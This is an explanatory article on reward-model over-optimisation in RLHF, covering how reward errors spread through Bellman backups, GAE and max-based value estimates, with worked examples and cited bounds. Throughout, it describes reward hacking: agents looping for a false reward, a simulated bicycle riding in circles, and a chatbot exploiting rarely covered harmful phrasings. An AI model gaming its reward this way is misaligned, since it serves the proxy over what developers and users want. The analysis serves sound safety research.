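# Reward-model over-optimisation and the Bellman backup: how errors in a learned reward spread through value estimates

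## Learned rewards, value functions and the Bellman backup

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In the standard case, the reward is a fixed part of the task, such as the score in a game. But nobody can write a formula for the reward in many tasks people now give AI systems, such as answering a question helpfully. Developers instead collect human judgements, train a network to predict them, and use its output as the reward. This network is called a reward model, and the whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the method from early control problems to ChatGPT, whose release made RLHF widely known.

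A reward model is an approximation and is wrong in places. Optimising heavily against it can keep raising the predicted reward while the quality people wanted stalls or falls. Researchers call this over-optimisation. The Bellman backup is the update that many reinforcement learning methods use to carry reward backwards in time, so that an early decision gets credit for reward that arrives later. It carries mistaken reward backwards in the same way, so a wrong score at one step can change the value a system places on many earlier choices.

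### States, actions and values

One of Lambert's introductory examples is a thermostat that learns to keep a room at 70°F. The state is the current temperature, and the action is to switch the heater on or off. The reward is 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. A policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$.

The learner's aim is to maximise the return, which is the sum of all rewards from now on. A discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks each reward according to how late it comes:

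$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

At $\gamma = 0$ only the immediate reward counts, and at $\gamma = 1$ a reward counts the same whenever it arrives.

The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$, and the action-value function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following $\pi$. Their difference, the advantage $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$, measures how much better the action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. The advantage averages to zero over actions drawn from $\pi$.

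### The backup on a three-state chain

The return from a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted return from the next state. Values therefore satisfy a recursive equation. For a fixed policy it reads

$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\big[\,r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\,V^\pi(s')\,\big]$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the places to which the action may lead. For the best possible policy, a maximum over actions replaces the average:

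$$V^*(s) = \max_a \big[\,r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\,V^*(s')\,\big]$$

A Bellman backup puts the current estimates of $V$ into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation and stores the result as the new estimate of $V(s)$.

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates these equations with a corridor of three states, numbered here 1 to 3 from top to bottom, with an exit at each end. The only moves are up and down. Leaving through the bottom exit gives a reward of 1, and every other move, including leaving through the top, gives 0. The table shows how the values change under the two backups when $\gamma = 0.9$ and every value starts at zero, first for a policy that moves up or down with equal probability, then with the maximum over moves.

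| Sweep | Coin-toss policy: states 1, 2, 3 | Maximum: states 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0, 0.225, 0.5 | 0, 0.9, 1 |
| 3 | 0.101, 0.225, 0.601 | 0.81, 0.9, 1 |
| Limit | 0.170, 0.378, 0.670 | 0.81, 0.9, 1 |

In the first sweep, only state 3's value changes. It becomes 0.5 under the coin-toss policy, which takes the rewarded exit half the time, and 1 under the maximum, which uses the best action. In the second sweep, state 2's value is updated from state 3's, giving $0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.225$ for the coin-toss policy and $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$ for the maximum. Each sweep carries the reward back one more state. The values settle after three sweeps with the maximum, but approach their limit gradually with the coin-toss policy because it moves back and forth between states.

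Both backups are contractions. As Murphy notes for the version with the maximum, each sweep shrinks the largest error in the values to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size. This error is measured against the correct values *for the reward supplied*, so if that reward is wrong, repeated backups converge just as reliably on the values for the wrong reward.

In state 2 of the corridor, moving down is worth 0.9. Moving up is worth $0.9 \times 0.81 = 0.729$, since the system can turn round and come back. The difference of 0.171 is the action gap, and an error in the comparison must exceed it to change the choice. At $\gamma = 1$ a detour does not reduce the return, so the gap in state 2 disappears and an error of any size can determine the choice.

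### Learning values from experience

Computing a backup exactly requires knowing where every action leads. A system that only has experience to go on can wait until an episode ends and move $V(s_t)$ towards the return it actually collected, which is the Monte Carlo method. Such returns are noisy, since each one adds up many chance events. Temporal-difference (TD) learning updates after a single step instead. It computes the TD error

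$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

and adds a fraction of it to $V(s_t)$. The target, $r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$, contains the learner's own estimate for the next state. Using one's own estimates as targets in this way is called bootstrapping.

Murphy traces this process in the same corridor using Q-learning, the TD method that uses the maximum. In the first episode, the system wanders until it happens to leave through the bottom exit, and only the value of moving down from state 3 changes, to 1. In the second episode, the value of moving down from state 2 rises to 0.9, and in the third, the value of moving down from state 1 rises to 0.81. If the 1 were an error, the same updates would still produce the 0.9 and the 0.81.

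Q-learning provably converges when it stores values in a table and visits every state and action often enough. Large problems have too many states for a table, so a neural network, called the critic, represents the value function instead. Training usually adjusts the critic to reduce the squared TD error, but the convergence guarantee no longer holds. The critic's estimates serve as its own training targets, and changing the estimate for one state alters the estimates for others. Murphy warns that the values can diverge.

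### The advantage estimate in PPO

Q-learning chooses the action with the highest estimated Q. Policy-gradient methods keep a separate policy network and raise the probability of actions with positive advantage while lowering that of actions with negative advantage. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the best-known algorithm for RLHF, is a policy-gradient method that also limits how much an update gains from moving an action's probability far from its earlier level. In language-model training, PPO's critic is another copy of the language model, used to predict a value at every token (a word or piece of a word).

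Nobody knows the true advantage, so PPO needs an estimate. The standard one comes from Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*. It is a weighted sum of TD errors, in which the error $k$ steps ahead has a weight of $(\gamma\lambda)^k$:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{k \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^k\,\delta_{t+k}$$

The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the learner relies on the critic. At $\lambda = 0$ only the first term remains, $r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, and everything beyond the next step is the critic's estimate. At $\lambda = 1$ each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these values cancel and leave the return actually collected minus $V(s_t)$. The critic is then only a baseline, so an error in it shifts the estimate for every action in that state by the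 same amount and favours none of them. Schulman and colleagues prove that this version introduces no bias however inaccurate the critic is, though its variance is high. When $\lambda$ is below 1, errors in the critic do bias the learning signal.

Suppose the policy in the corridor always moves down, and the critic has the right values for states 1 and 3 but assigns state 2 a value of 1.4 instead of 0.9. The true advantage of moving down from state 1 is zero, because the policy always moves down. The estimated advantage is 0.45 at $\lambda = 0$, about 0.02 at $\lambda = 0.95$, and exactly 0 at $\lambda = 1$.

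Lambert gives $\lambda = 0.95$ as a common default for language models. At that setting, the critic has almost no influence over three steps, but it supplies nearly the whole signal for the opening of a long response. With $\gamma = 1$, also the usual choice, a reward that arrives 100 tokens later enters the estimate directly with a weight of $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6 per cent. The remaining weight falls on the critic's estimates at the tokens in between.

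No setting of $\lambda$ corrects a wrong reward, because the $r$ terms in the formula are the reward model's outputs. At $\lambda = 1$, their errors enter the estimate in full.

### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

People find it hard to give an answer a consistent mark out of ten and easier to say which of two answers is better. Most reward models therefore learn from pairs. The Bradley-Terry model, an older statistical model of contests, turns two scores into a probability of winning. For a prompt $x$ and responses $y_1$ and $y_2$,

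$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 points gives about 0.88. Training minimises the loss $-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$, where $y_c$ is the response the annotator chose and $y_r$ is the one they rejected. The loss is about 0.13 when the chosen response leads by 2 points and about 2.13 when it trails by 2, so the largest corrections come from pairs that the model ranks wrongly by a wide margin. The network is usually a language model with its final layer replaced by a single numerical output.

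Adding the same constant to every score leaves the loss unchanged, so comparison data can identify only relative rewards, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. This is harmless when ranking two answers to one prompt, but when a learner adds up scores over many steps, a constant bonus per step makes longer episodes look better.

Comparisons also don't show why one answer was preferred. In an example that Liu and colleagues take from the PRISM dataset of human feedback, a user asks who the South African president is. One model gives just the name Jacob Zuma. The preferred answer names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change and the user should check recent sources. This answer is more up to date, but it is also longer and more cautious, and a reward model trained on many such pairs may learn to give higher scores for the length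 or the caution.

### A response as a sequence of decisions

A language model writes one token at a time, so researchers can treat its response as an episode of reinforcement learning. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, Sun and van der Schaar (2025) define the state as the text so far and the action as the next token. Each action appends its token to the text to form the new state. For instance, the model might add "is" to "The color of the sky", and then "blue". These transitions are deterministic, unlike a robot's movements. The setup lacks a reward, which has to come from data.

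The reward model usually scores the finished response, so the reward is assigned to the last token. In the notation of *TLCR* (2024), a paper on finer-grained alternatives, $r_t = R(x,y)$ at the final token and $r_t = 0$ at every other. Implementations commonly also subtract a penalty at each token based on the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's output distribution has moved from the starting model's.

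Many researchers treat the entire response, rather than each token, as one action with one reward, a set-up known as a contextual bandit. There is then no later state whose value could be passed back, so no Bellman backup is needed. *SPPO* (2026) does this for long reasoning tasks, arguing that a token-level critic has to break a single final outcome into noisy signals for individual tokens. SPPO's value function estimates only how solvable the prompt is. *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) instead argues for defining rewards token by token.

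*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that reward learning in control problems usually assumes that a trajectory's reward is the sum of the rewards for its steps. The fitting procedure can divide that total among the steps in whatever way best fits the data. A reward learned this way can be wrong at any step, as can a process reward model, which scores each step of a language model's solution.

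### Over-optimisation and three sources of error

The true reward expresses what the designers want, and training maximises a proxy reward in its place. Over-optimisation occurs when further training raises the proxy while the true reward stalls or falls. For example, annotators may tend to choose fuller answers, which are often better. The reward model then learns to give higher scores for length and a confident tone. At first the policy improves by writing fuller answers, but later it pads them and the score still rises. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised policy has become better at earning the proxy reward on new prompts as well as old ones.

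A poor result under the true reward can have several causes, which are easy to confuse in experiments. One is *reward error*, the proxy reward minus the true reward for a given state and action. Suppose a reward model assigns 1.2 to the top exit of the corridor, which is truly worth 0. Exact backups with the maximum then give the three states values of 1.2, 1.08 and 1, with no error in the calculation itself. Moving up from state 2 now looks best, but a system that does so ends with a true return of 0 when 0.9 was available.

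*Value-estimation error* is the difference between the critic's estimate and the return that the policy would actually collect under the reward in use. It can occur even when the reward is correct, because data is scarce or because the critic bootstraps from bad estimates. The critic that estimated the value of state 2 as 1.4 had only this kind of error.

*Selection*, which means always taking whatever scores highest, favours overestimates. Suppose two moves are both worth 0.9, and each estimate is independently 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low with equal probability. Each estimate is right on average, but the higher of the two is 1.0 three times in four and 0.8 otherwise, which averages 0.95. Picking the response that a reward model scores highest has the same effect, so selection can act on both reward errors and value errors.

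An exact backup computes the proxy's return correctly and adds no error of its own. With the coin-toss policy in the corridor, the false 1.2 at the top exit raises the values of the three states by about 0.80, 0.45 and 0.20, so the error shrinks at every state on the way back. No decision changes, because the policy is fixed. It is therefore unclear in what sense the backup can make reward errors worse.

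Because a return sums many rewards, small errors of the same sign at every step could add up to a large one. An error in one reward can also affect choices in other states. Once the policy follows the values, the single false reward reverses the choice in state 2, even though the reward model scored both moves there correctly. A learned critic can add further error because it bootstraps from its own inaccurate estimates, and taking a maximum over them tends to select those that are too high.

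## What mathematics says about a reward error carried through the backup

In the corridor, the false reward of 1.2 at the top exit raised every state's value under the coin-toss policy. Each increase equals the value that state would have if the corridor's only reward were 1.2 for leaving through the top. The same relation holds in every environment as long as the policy stays fixed, and most mathematical results on reward errors build on it.

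### The error has its own Bellman equation

Let $r$ be the true reward, $\hat r$ the proxy reward and $e = \hat r - r$ the reward error. For a fixed policy $\pi$, the action values under the two rewards satisfy

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,Q(s',a'), \qquad \hat Q(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,\hat Q(s',a')$$

where $a'$ is the action that $\pi$ takes in the next state $s'$. Both averages run over the same next states and actions, because changing the reward changes neither the environment nor the policy. Subtracting the first equation from the second, and writing $\Delta = \hat Q - Q$, gives

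$$\Delta(s,a) = e(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,\Delta(s',a')$$

This is a Bellman equation with the reward error in the place of the reward. Its solution is the expected discounted sum of the errors along the path:

$$\Delta(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,e(s_0,a_0) + \gamma\, e(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2 e(s_2,a_2) + \dots\big]$$

An exact backup therefore only adds up the reward errors in the states the policy visits. Errors of opposite sign cancel, and errors in states the policy never reaches have no effect. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) derives the same kind of recursion for errors in a simulator's next-state predictions.

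In *On Training in Imagination*, Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) prove a matching result for policy-gradient training. Training on a biased reward follows the true gradient plus the gradient of the discounted sum of biases, so the bias alters learning only to the extent that changing the policy changes how much bias the policy collects.

### How large the error can become

Suppose the reward error never exceeds $\varepsilon$ in size. The discounted sum then cannot exceed $\varepsilon(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots)$, so

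$$|\Delta(s,a)| \le \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

The multiplier $1/(1-\gamma)$ is 10 at $\gamma = 0.9$, 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$ and 1,000 at $\gamma = 0.999$. No smaller multiplier would be correct in general. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) gives an example that reaches this multiplier, in which a state always leads back to itself and has a true reward of 1 but a modelled reward of $1 - \varepsilon$.

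The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, bounds the value error caused by a wrong model of the environment. Its term for errors in the transition probabilities contains $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, and *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) therefore describes reward error as less severe than transition error. When the policy is fixed, a wrong reward does not affect which states are predicted, but an error in the transition model carries into the prediction of every later state.

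A second bound concerns the loss in true return when the system adopts the policy that is best under the proxy. The proxy can undervalue the truly best policy by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, and it can overvalue the adopted policy by at most the same amount. The adopted policy scores at least as well under the proxy, so its true return can fall short by no more than

$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

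This limit is also attainable. Suppose one self-repeating state has a true reward of $2\varepsilon$ per step and another has a true reward of 0, but the proxy assigns $\varepsilon$ to both. A system that optimises the proxy may then settle in the second state and lose $2\varepsilon$ of true reward at every step.

An older paper, Singh and Yee's *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, also covers errors in the values. If a system looks one step ahead and takes the action that seems best, using rewards wrong by up to $\varepsilon$ and state values wrong by up to $\eta$, its loss is at most $(2\varepsilon + 2\gamma\eta)/(1-\gamma)$. An exact backup of the proxy produces value errors of up to $\eta = \varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. Substituting this into the formula gives $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, which at $\gamma = 0.99$ is 100 times the bound above.

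The difference comes from the bounds' assumptions. An exact backup computes all values from one reward function, and this consistency limits the damage even if the reward function is wrong. A critic's estimation errors need not be consistent with any single reward function, so value errors of the same size can do more harm when they come from the critic.

### Why the action gap matters more than the size of the error

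The bound on value error grows with the horizon in proportion to the largest possible return, which is $1/(1-\gamma)$ if rewards lie between 0 and 1. If a reward model is wrong by 0.05 at every step, the error in the return can reach 0.5 out of 10 when $\gamma = 0.9$ and 5 out of 100 when $\gamma = 0.99$, which is 5 per cent in both cases.

A longer horizon does harm when the differences between action values don't grow along with the errors, which is common in tasks with a single reward at the end. In state 2 of the corridor, the action gap is $\gamma - \gamma^3$. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 shrinks this gap almost ninefold, from 0.171 to 0.020, while the possible value error grows tenfold.

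*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) considers an operator who must decide when to replace an ageing engine. At high mileage, replacing the engine has a value 0.2310 higher than keeping it. Suppose each value estimate has an independent, normally distributed error. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.05, keeping the engine wrongly looks better about once in 2,000 cases. If the standard deviation is 0.5, this happens 37 per cent of the time.

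### A loop that pays a false reward

Suppose a system can either finish a task, which gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, or go round a useless loop, which takes one step and returns it to the same state. The loop's true reward is 0, but the reward model assigns it 0.15, an error equal to 1.5 per cent of the reward for finishing.

Looping forever has a proxy return of $0.15/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.99$ this is 15, which is higher than the proxy return for finishing the task, so the system loops and its true return drops from 10 to 0. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the proxy return for looping is only 1.5, so the system finishes the task.

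| $\gamma$ | Proxy return from looping for ever | True cost of finishing one step later | Bound on the loss, $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ | Choice under the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.5 | 1 | 3 | Finish |
| 0.98 | 7.5 | 0.2 | 15 | Finish |
| 0.99 | 15 | 0.1 | 30 | Loop |
| 0.999 | 150 | 0.01 | 300 | Loop |

The third column is the action gap. Going round the loop once and then finishing is truly worth $10\gamma$, which is $10(1-\gamma)$ less than finishing at once. The loop has the higher estimated value when its false reward exceeds this gap, which happens when $\gamma$ is above 0.985. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the choice reverses in the second sweep of the backup, when going round once and then finishing is valued at $0.15 + 9.9 = 10.05$. The choice is wrong long before the error in the state's value becomes large, because that value climbs slowly towards 15 and needs about 160 more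 sweeps to come within 1 of it.

The table also shows that the bound is conservative. At $\gamma = 0.9$, it limits the loss to 3, and the only alternative to finishing would lose more than that, so the system is guaranteed to finish. At $\gamma = 0.98$, the bound allows a loss of 15, although the system still chooses correctly.

Lowering the discount factor reduces the value of the loop, but it also reduces the value of genuine reward that arrives late. If the reward of 10 is 30 steps away and the loop is available from the start, no discount factor makes finishing the task worth more than the loop. The task compares most favourably at $\gamma \approx 0.97$, where finishing is worth about 3.7 and the loop 4.65.

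Researchers can build such loops on purpose in gridworlds, but one also appeared by accident in early work on learning to ride a simulated bicycle. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), quoted in Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), rewarded the system for driving towards a goal and did not penalise it for driving away. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, collecting the reward each time it rode towards the goal.

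### Errors that add up and errors that average out

The loop produces a large value error because it repeats the same reward error with the same sign. At $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of $+\varepsilon$ at every step adds $100\varepsilon$ to a long return.

Independent errors accumulate much more slowly. Suppose the error at each state has mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, errors at different states are unrelated, and the path never visits a state twice. The variances then add, each with the square of its discount:

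$$\sigma^2(1 + \gamma^2 + \gamma^4 + \dots) = \frac{\sigma^2}{1-\gamma^2}$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$, the standard deviation of the total error is about $7\sigma$, while a constant error is multiplied by 100. At $\gamma = 0.999$, the standard deviation is about $22\sigma$, and a constant error is multiplied by 1,000.

The condition about revisiting matters because a trained reward model returns the same wrong score each time it scores the same state. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the standard deviation is about $32\sigma$ on a path that cycles through ten states forever, and the full $100\sigma$ in a loop of a single state. Reward models also tend to make related errors in related states. For instance, one that overrates length will overrate most steps of a long-winded solution, even if no two steps are identical.

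REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, weights each action's update by the return that followed it. Timor and colleagues prove that its average gradient stays correct when the reward noise has zero mean and is drawn afresh at every reading. The noise adds variance, which shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of trajectories. Disagreement among annotators who score each trajectory anew is close to this case. The paper's analysis treats the errors of a fixed reward model as bias, which collecting more trajectories doesn't remove.

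### Errors that leave the best policy unchanged

Some reward errors do no harm at any size. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) identified the main family while looking for safe ways to give a learner extra guidance. Assign any number $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, to each state, and add to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ the term

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Along a path, the discounted sum of these terms is

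$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big) + \gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big) + \gamma^2\big(\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)\big) + \dots$$

Each potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so everything cancels except $-\Phi(s_0)$, provided the potential is bounded and is zero wherever an episode can end. The proof in Klassen's slides shows that every action value in state $s$ shifts by the same $-\Phi(s)$, so the ranking of the actions does not change. A potential of 1,000 in one state would produce large reward errors on transitions into and out of that state without changing the best policy.

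Klassen applies this to a small version of the bicycle problem without discounting, in which each move has a reward of $-1$. Adding a bonus of 3 for moving in the right direction gives a step forward and a step back a total reward of $2 - 1 = 1$, so an agent can accumulate reward indefinitely by going back and forth. With a potential that rises by 3 per state in that direction, the step back also loses 3. The round trip then has a total reward of $2 - 4 = -2$, the same as without the bonus.

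Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves that a learner receiving these extra rewards makes the same updates as one that starts with the potentials added to its initial Q-values. An error of this form is therefore equivalent to a different initial guess, which may slow learning down or speed it up but still leads to the same best policy. According to *Calculus on MDPs* (2022), Ng and colleagues also showed that no other additive change to the reward preserves the best policies for every possible set of transitions. A reward model's errors would take exactly this form only by coincidence, or because the training data could not rule it out.

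Suppose people compare whole trajectories that begin and end in the same states, and the reward model scores each by the plain sum of its step rewards. An error of the form $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ then adds the same amount to both scores, so the comparisons cannot reveal the error. It is harmless if the system later plans with $\gamma = 1$. With a smaller $\gamma$, the cancellation is incomplete and leaves a bonus of $(1-\gamma)\Phi(s')$ at each step, which favours staying in states where $\Phi$ is high.

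A constant offset $c$ at every step, which comparisons between trajectories of equal length cannot reveal, is a related case. Over an episode of $T$ steps it adds

$$c\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}$$

to the return. This is the same for every policy if all episodes have equal length or never end, and the offset then changes no decision. If lengths differ, a negative offset favours short episodes just as a positive one favours long ones. Adding 0.15 to *every* reward in the loop example makes finishing worth 10.15 and looping worth 15 at $\gamma = 0.99$, so the system loops just as before.

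### Low average error does not bound the loss

The bounds so far assume a limit on the reward error in every state, which developers cannot measure. They can measure the average error on data like the training data, but that average can be low even when the error in a rare state is large.

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), summarising their paper for the ICML machine-learning conference, ask when a low average error in the reward model is enough to ensure low *regret*. They scale regret from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst, and measure reward error as a fraction of the range of true rewards. They call a data distribution $D$ *safe*, for a given error level $\varepsilon$ and regret level $L$, if every policy that is optimal for any reward model with average error at most $\varepsilon$ on $D$ has regret below $L$.

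Their first theorem is encouraging. If $D$ gives some probability to every state-action pair, it is safe for some sufficiently small $\varepsilon$. The difficulty lies in how small. They prove safety when

$$\varepsilon < \frac{1-\gamma}{\sqrt 2}\cdot\frac{\text{range of returns}}{\text{range of rewards}}\cdot \min_{s,a} D(s,a)\cdot L$$

and show that nobody can improve this condition by more than a factor of $\sqrt 2$. The rarest state-action pair sets the permitted error.

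In the loop example, suppose that $\gamma = 0.99$, the loop accounts for one training sample in 1,000, and the reward model is exactly right everywhere else. The average error is $0.15 \times 0.001 = 0.00015$, or 0.000015 as a fraction of the reward range of 10. This reward model is excellent by ordinary standards, yet the policy that maximises it has the worst possible regret. Fluri and colleagues' condition, with $L = 1$, requires an average error below about 0.000007. If the loop made up only one sample in a million, the same failure would occur with an average error 1,000 times smaller.

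In tasks where good behaviour earns reward at every step, the range of returns can grow in proportion to $1/(1-\gamma)$. When it does, it cancels the factor $1-\gamma$, and a longer horizon does not require a more accurate reward model. In the loop example, however, the returns range from 0 to 10 at any discount factor, so the permitted error shrinks as the horizon grows.

Fluri and colleagues find that many realistic data distributions are unsafe when $\varepsilon$ and $L$ are fixed in advance. A distribution $D$ is unsafe if some policy has regret of at least $L$ and visits only state-action pairs whose total probability under $D$ is below $\varepsilon$. A reward model can assign very high rewards to those pairs and be correct everywhere else, barely raising its average error. In some environments every distribution is unsafe. If there are 100 bad policies and no two share a state-action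 pair, the pairs visited by at least one of them must make up no more than 1 per cent of the data, however developers collect it. Fluri and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that can phrase a harmful answer in countless styles, such as replacing each space with a cat emoji, some of which will hardly appear in the training data.

A penalty for moving away from a reference policy does not remove the problem. In RLHF with a KL penalty, data sampled from the reference policy is provably unsafe if, for every prompt, that policy gives a sufficiently low probability to some bad response. The proof treats each response as a single action, so poor data coverage and a search for the highest score are enough to cause the failure without a backup. In tasks with many steps, the backup can also let a small error in a rare state outweigh a large true reward elsewhere.

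### Hackable rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask whether a proxy could be imperfect and still safe to optimise to any degree. They write $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for a policy's expected returns under two reward functions. The pair of reward functions is *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

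Moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then raises one return and lowers the other. If no such pair of policies exists, raising the proxy return never lowers the true return.

One of their examples is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room has a true reward of 1. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is unhackable because it never ranks a worse result above a better one, even though it ignores the kitchen. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen.

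Such partial proxies are safe only because the robot has a limited list of deterministic policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that if all stochastic policies are available, an unhackable proxy must either rank every policy exactly as the true reward does or assign the same return to all of them. This is because expected return is linear in how often a policy visits each state-action pair, so each reward function corresponds to a direction in the space of visit frequencies along which return rises. If two reward functions have different directions, some small change of policy raises return under one and lowers it under the other. The result still holds for the set of policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, because that set still allows small changes in every direction.

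A proxy can be hackable even when maximising it produces the intended behaviour. Suppose the loop example with $\gamma = 0.9$ has a third option, an exit with a true reward of 1 that the proxy scores correctly. Looping ranks above this exit under the proxy, with a value of 1.5, but below it under the true reward, so the pair of rewards is hackable. A system that maximises the proxy still finishes the task and receives the full reward of 10. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict", partly because it counts pairs of policies that training would be unlikely to encounter.

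*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) sets out a narrower definition of hackability that Laidlaw and colleagues proposed in 2024. It considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under a reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it has a lower true return than the reference policy. This is closer to what developers want to know, which is whether optimisation left them worse off.

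### What worst-case bounds leave open

A worst-case bound covers the most damaging error that its assumptions allow, but does not show how often training produces one. Timor and colleagues compared such a bound with the actual error in the return in 525 simulated cases, in which both the reward and the model of the environment contained errors. The bound held in every case. In the median case the error was 1.5 per cent of the bound, though in a few cases it came within 0.1 per cent of the bound.

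The theorems on data distributions also describe the worst case. One adversarially chosen reward model is enough to make a distribution unsafe, and Fluri and colleagues leave open how likely ordinary training is to produce such a model. In practice, a reward model's average accuracy partly predicts how well the resulting policy performs. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on data with different shares of flipped labels and used each in turn as the true reward for the others. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the resulting policy's performance was 0.75 when the system picked the best-scoring of several responses, and 0.61 under PPO. However, reward models of similar accuracy could lead to quite different policy performance.

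The learning algorithm also affects which errors matter. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analyse policy-gradient training on a single prompt, where an output's direct influence on the update is proportional to its current probability. They prove that wrong rewards for outputs the starting policy rarely produces have a negligible effect over a limited period of training. The longer the training, the rarer these outputs must be at the start for the guarantee to hold, with the maximum starting probability falling exponentially with training time. Fluri and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about rare outputs because they assume that the system finds the policy with the highest proxy reward, however long that takes.

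Some reward errors help training. In one experiment by Shang and colleagues, the best output had a true reward of 1, a mediocre one had 0.8 and all others had −1. When they trained on these correct rewards, the policy first concentrated on the mediocre output and stalled there, because that output was initially more probable than the best one. When they falsely scored the mediocre output at −1, the policy moved straight to the best one.

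Their analysis covers single-step episodes and updates that weight each output by its probability. A Bellman backup that takes the maximum over actions doesn't weight them this way, so it can pass an action's full estimated value back to earlier states even if the current policy almost never takes that action.

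## How choosing the highest estimate adds errors of its own

In the earlier example, two moves were each worth 0.9, but the higher of their two unbiased estimates averaged 0.95. A Bellman backup that takes the maximum passes this kind of overestimate to earlier states, even if the reward is correct.

### Why the maximum is too high on average

Suppose $m$ actions in a state have the same true value, and each estimate has an independent error that is equally likely to fall anywhere between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. Each error averages zero, but the largest of them does not. It can be low only if all $m$ errors are low at once, which becomes less likely as $m$ grows. Its average works out at $\varepsilon(m-1)/(m+1)$. The backup multiplies this by the discount factor, so the updated value is too high by an average of

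$$\gamma\,\varepsilon\,\frac{m-1}{m+1}$$

Thrun and Schwartz (1993) derived this figure in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, the first analysis of the problem. At $\gamma = 0.99$, it is $0.33\varepsilon$ for two actions and $0.81\varepsilon$ for 10.

With errors of this kind, the bias is largest when all the actions are equally good. It is zero when the action gap exceeds $2\varepsilon$, because the best action then always has the highest estimate, and the error in that estimate averages zero. Thrun and Schwartz therefore expect more overestimation in navigation, where many moves are about equally good, than in games with few good moves.

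When several actions are equally good, picking the one with the highest estimate does no harm at that state. The harm comes at earlier states, where the agent compares the inflated value with others. If every backup adds the same overestimate, the estimated values of distant states climb towards $\gamma c/(1-\gamma)$, where $c = \varepsilon(m-1)/(m+1)$. With $m = 10$ actions, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, this limit is 8.1, even in a task whose only reward is 1 for reaching a goal. States far from the goal then look better than the goal. Here, Thrun and Schwartz's analysis predicts failure at any discount factor above about 0.92.

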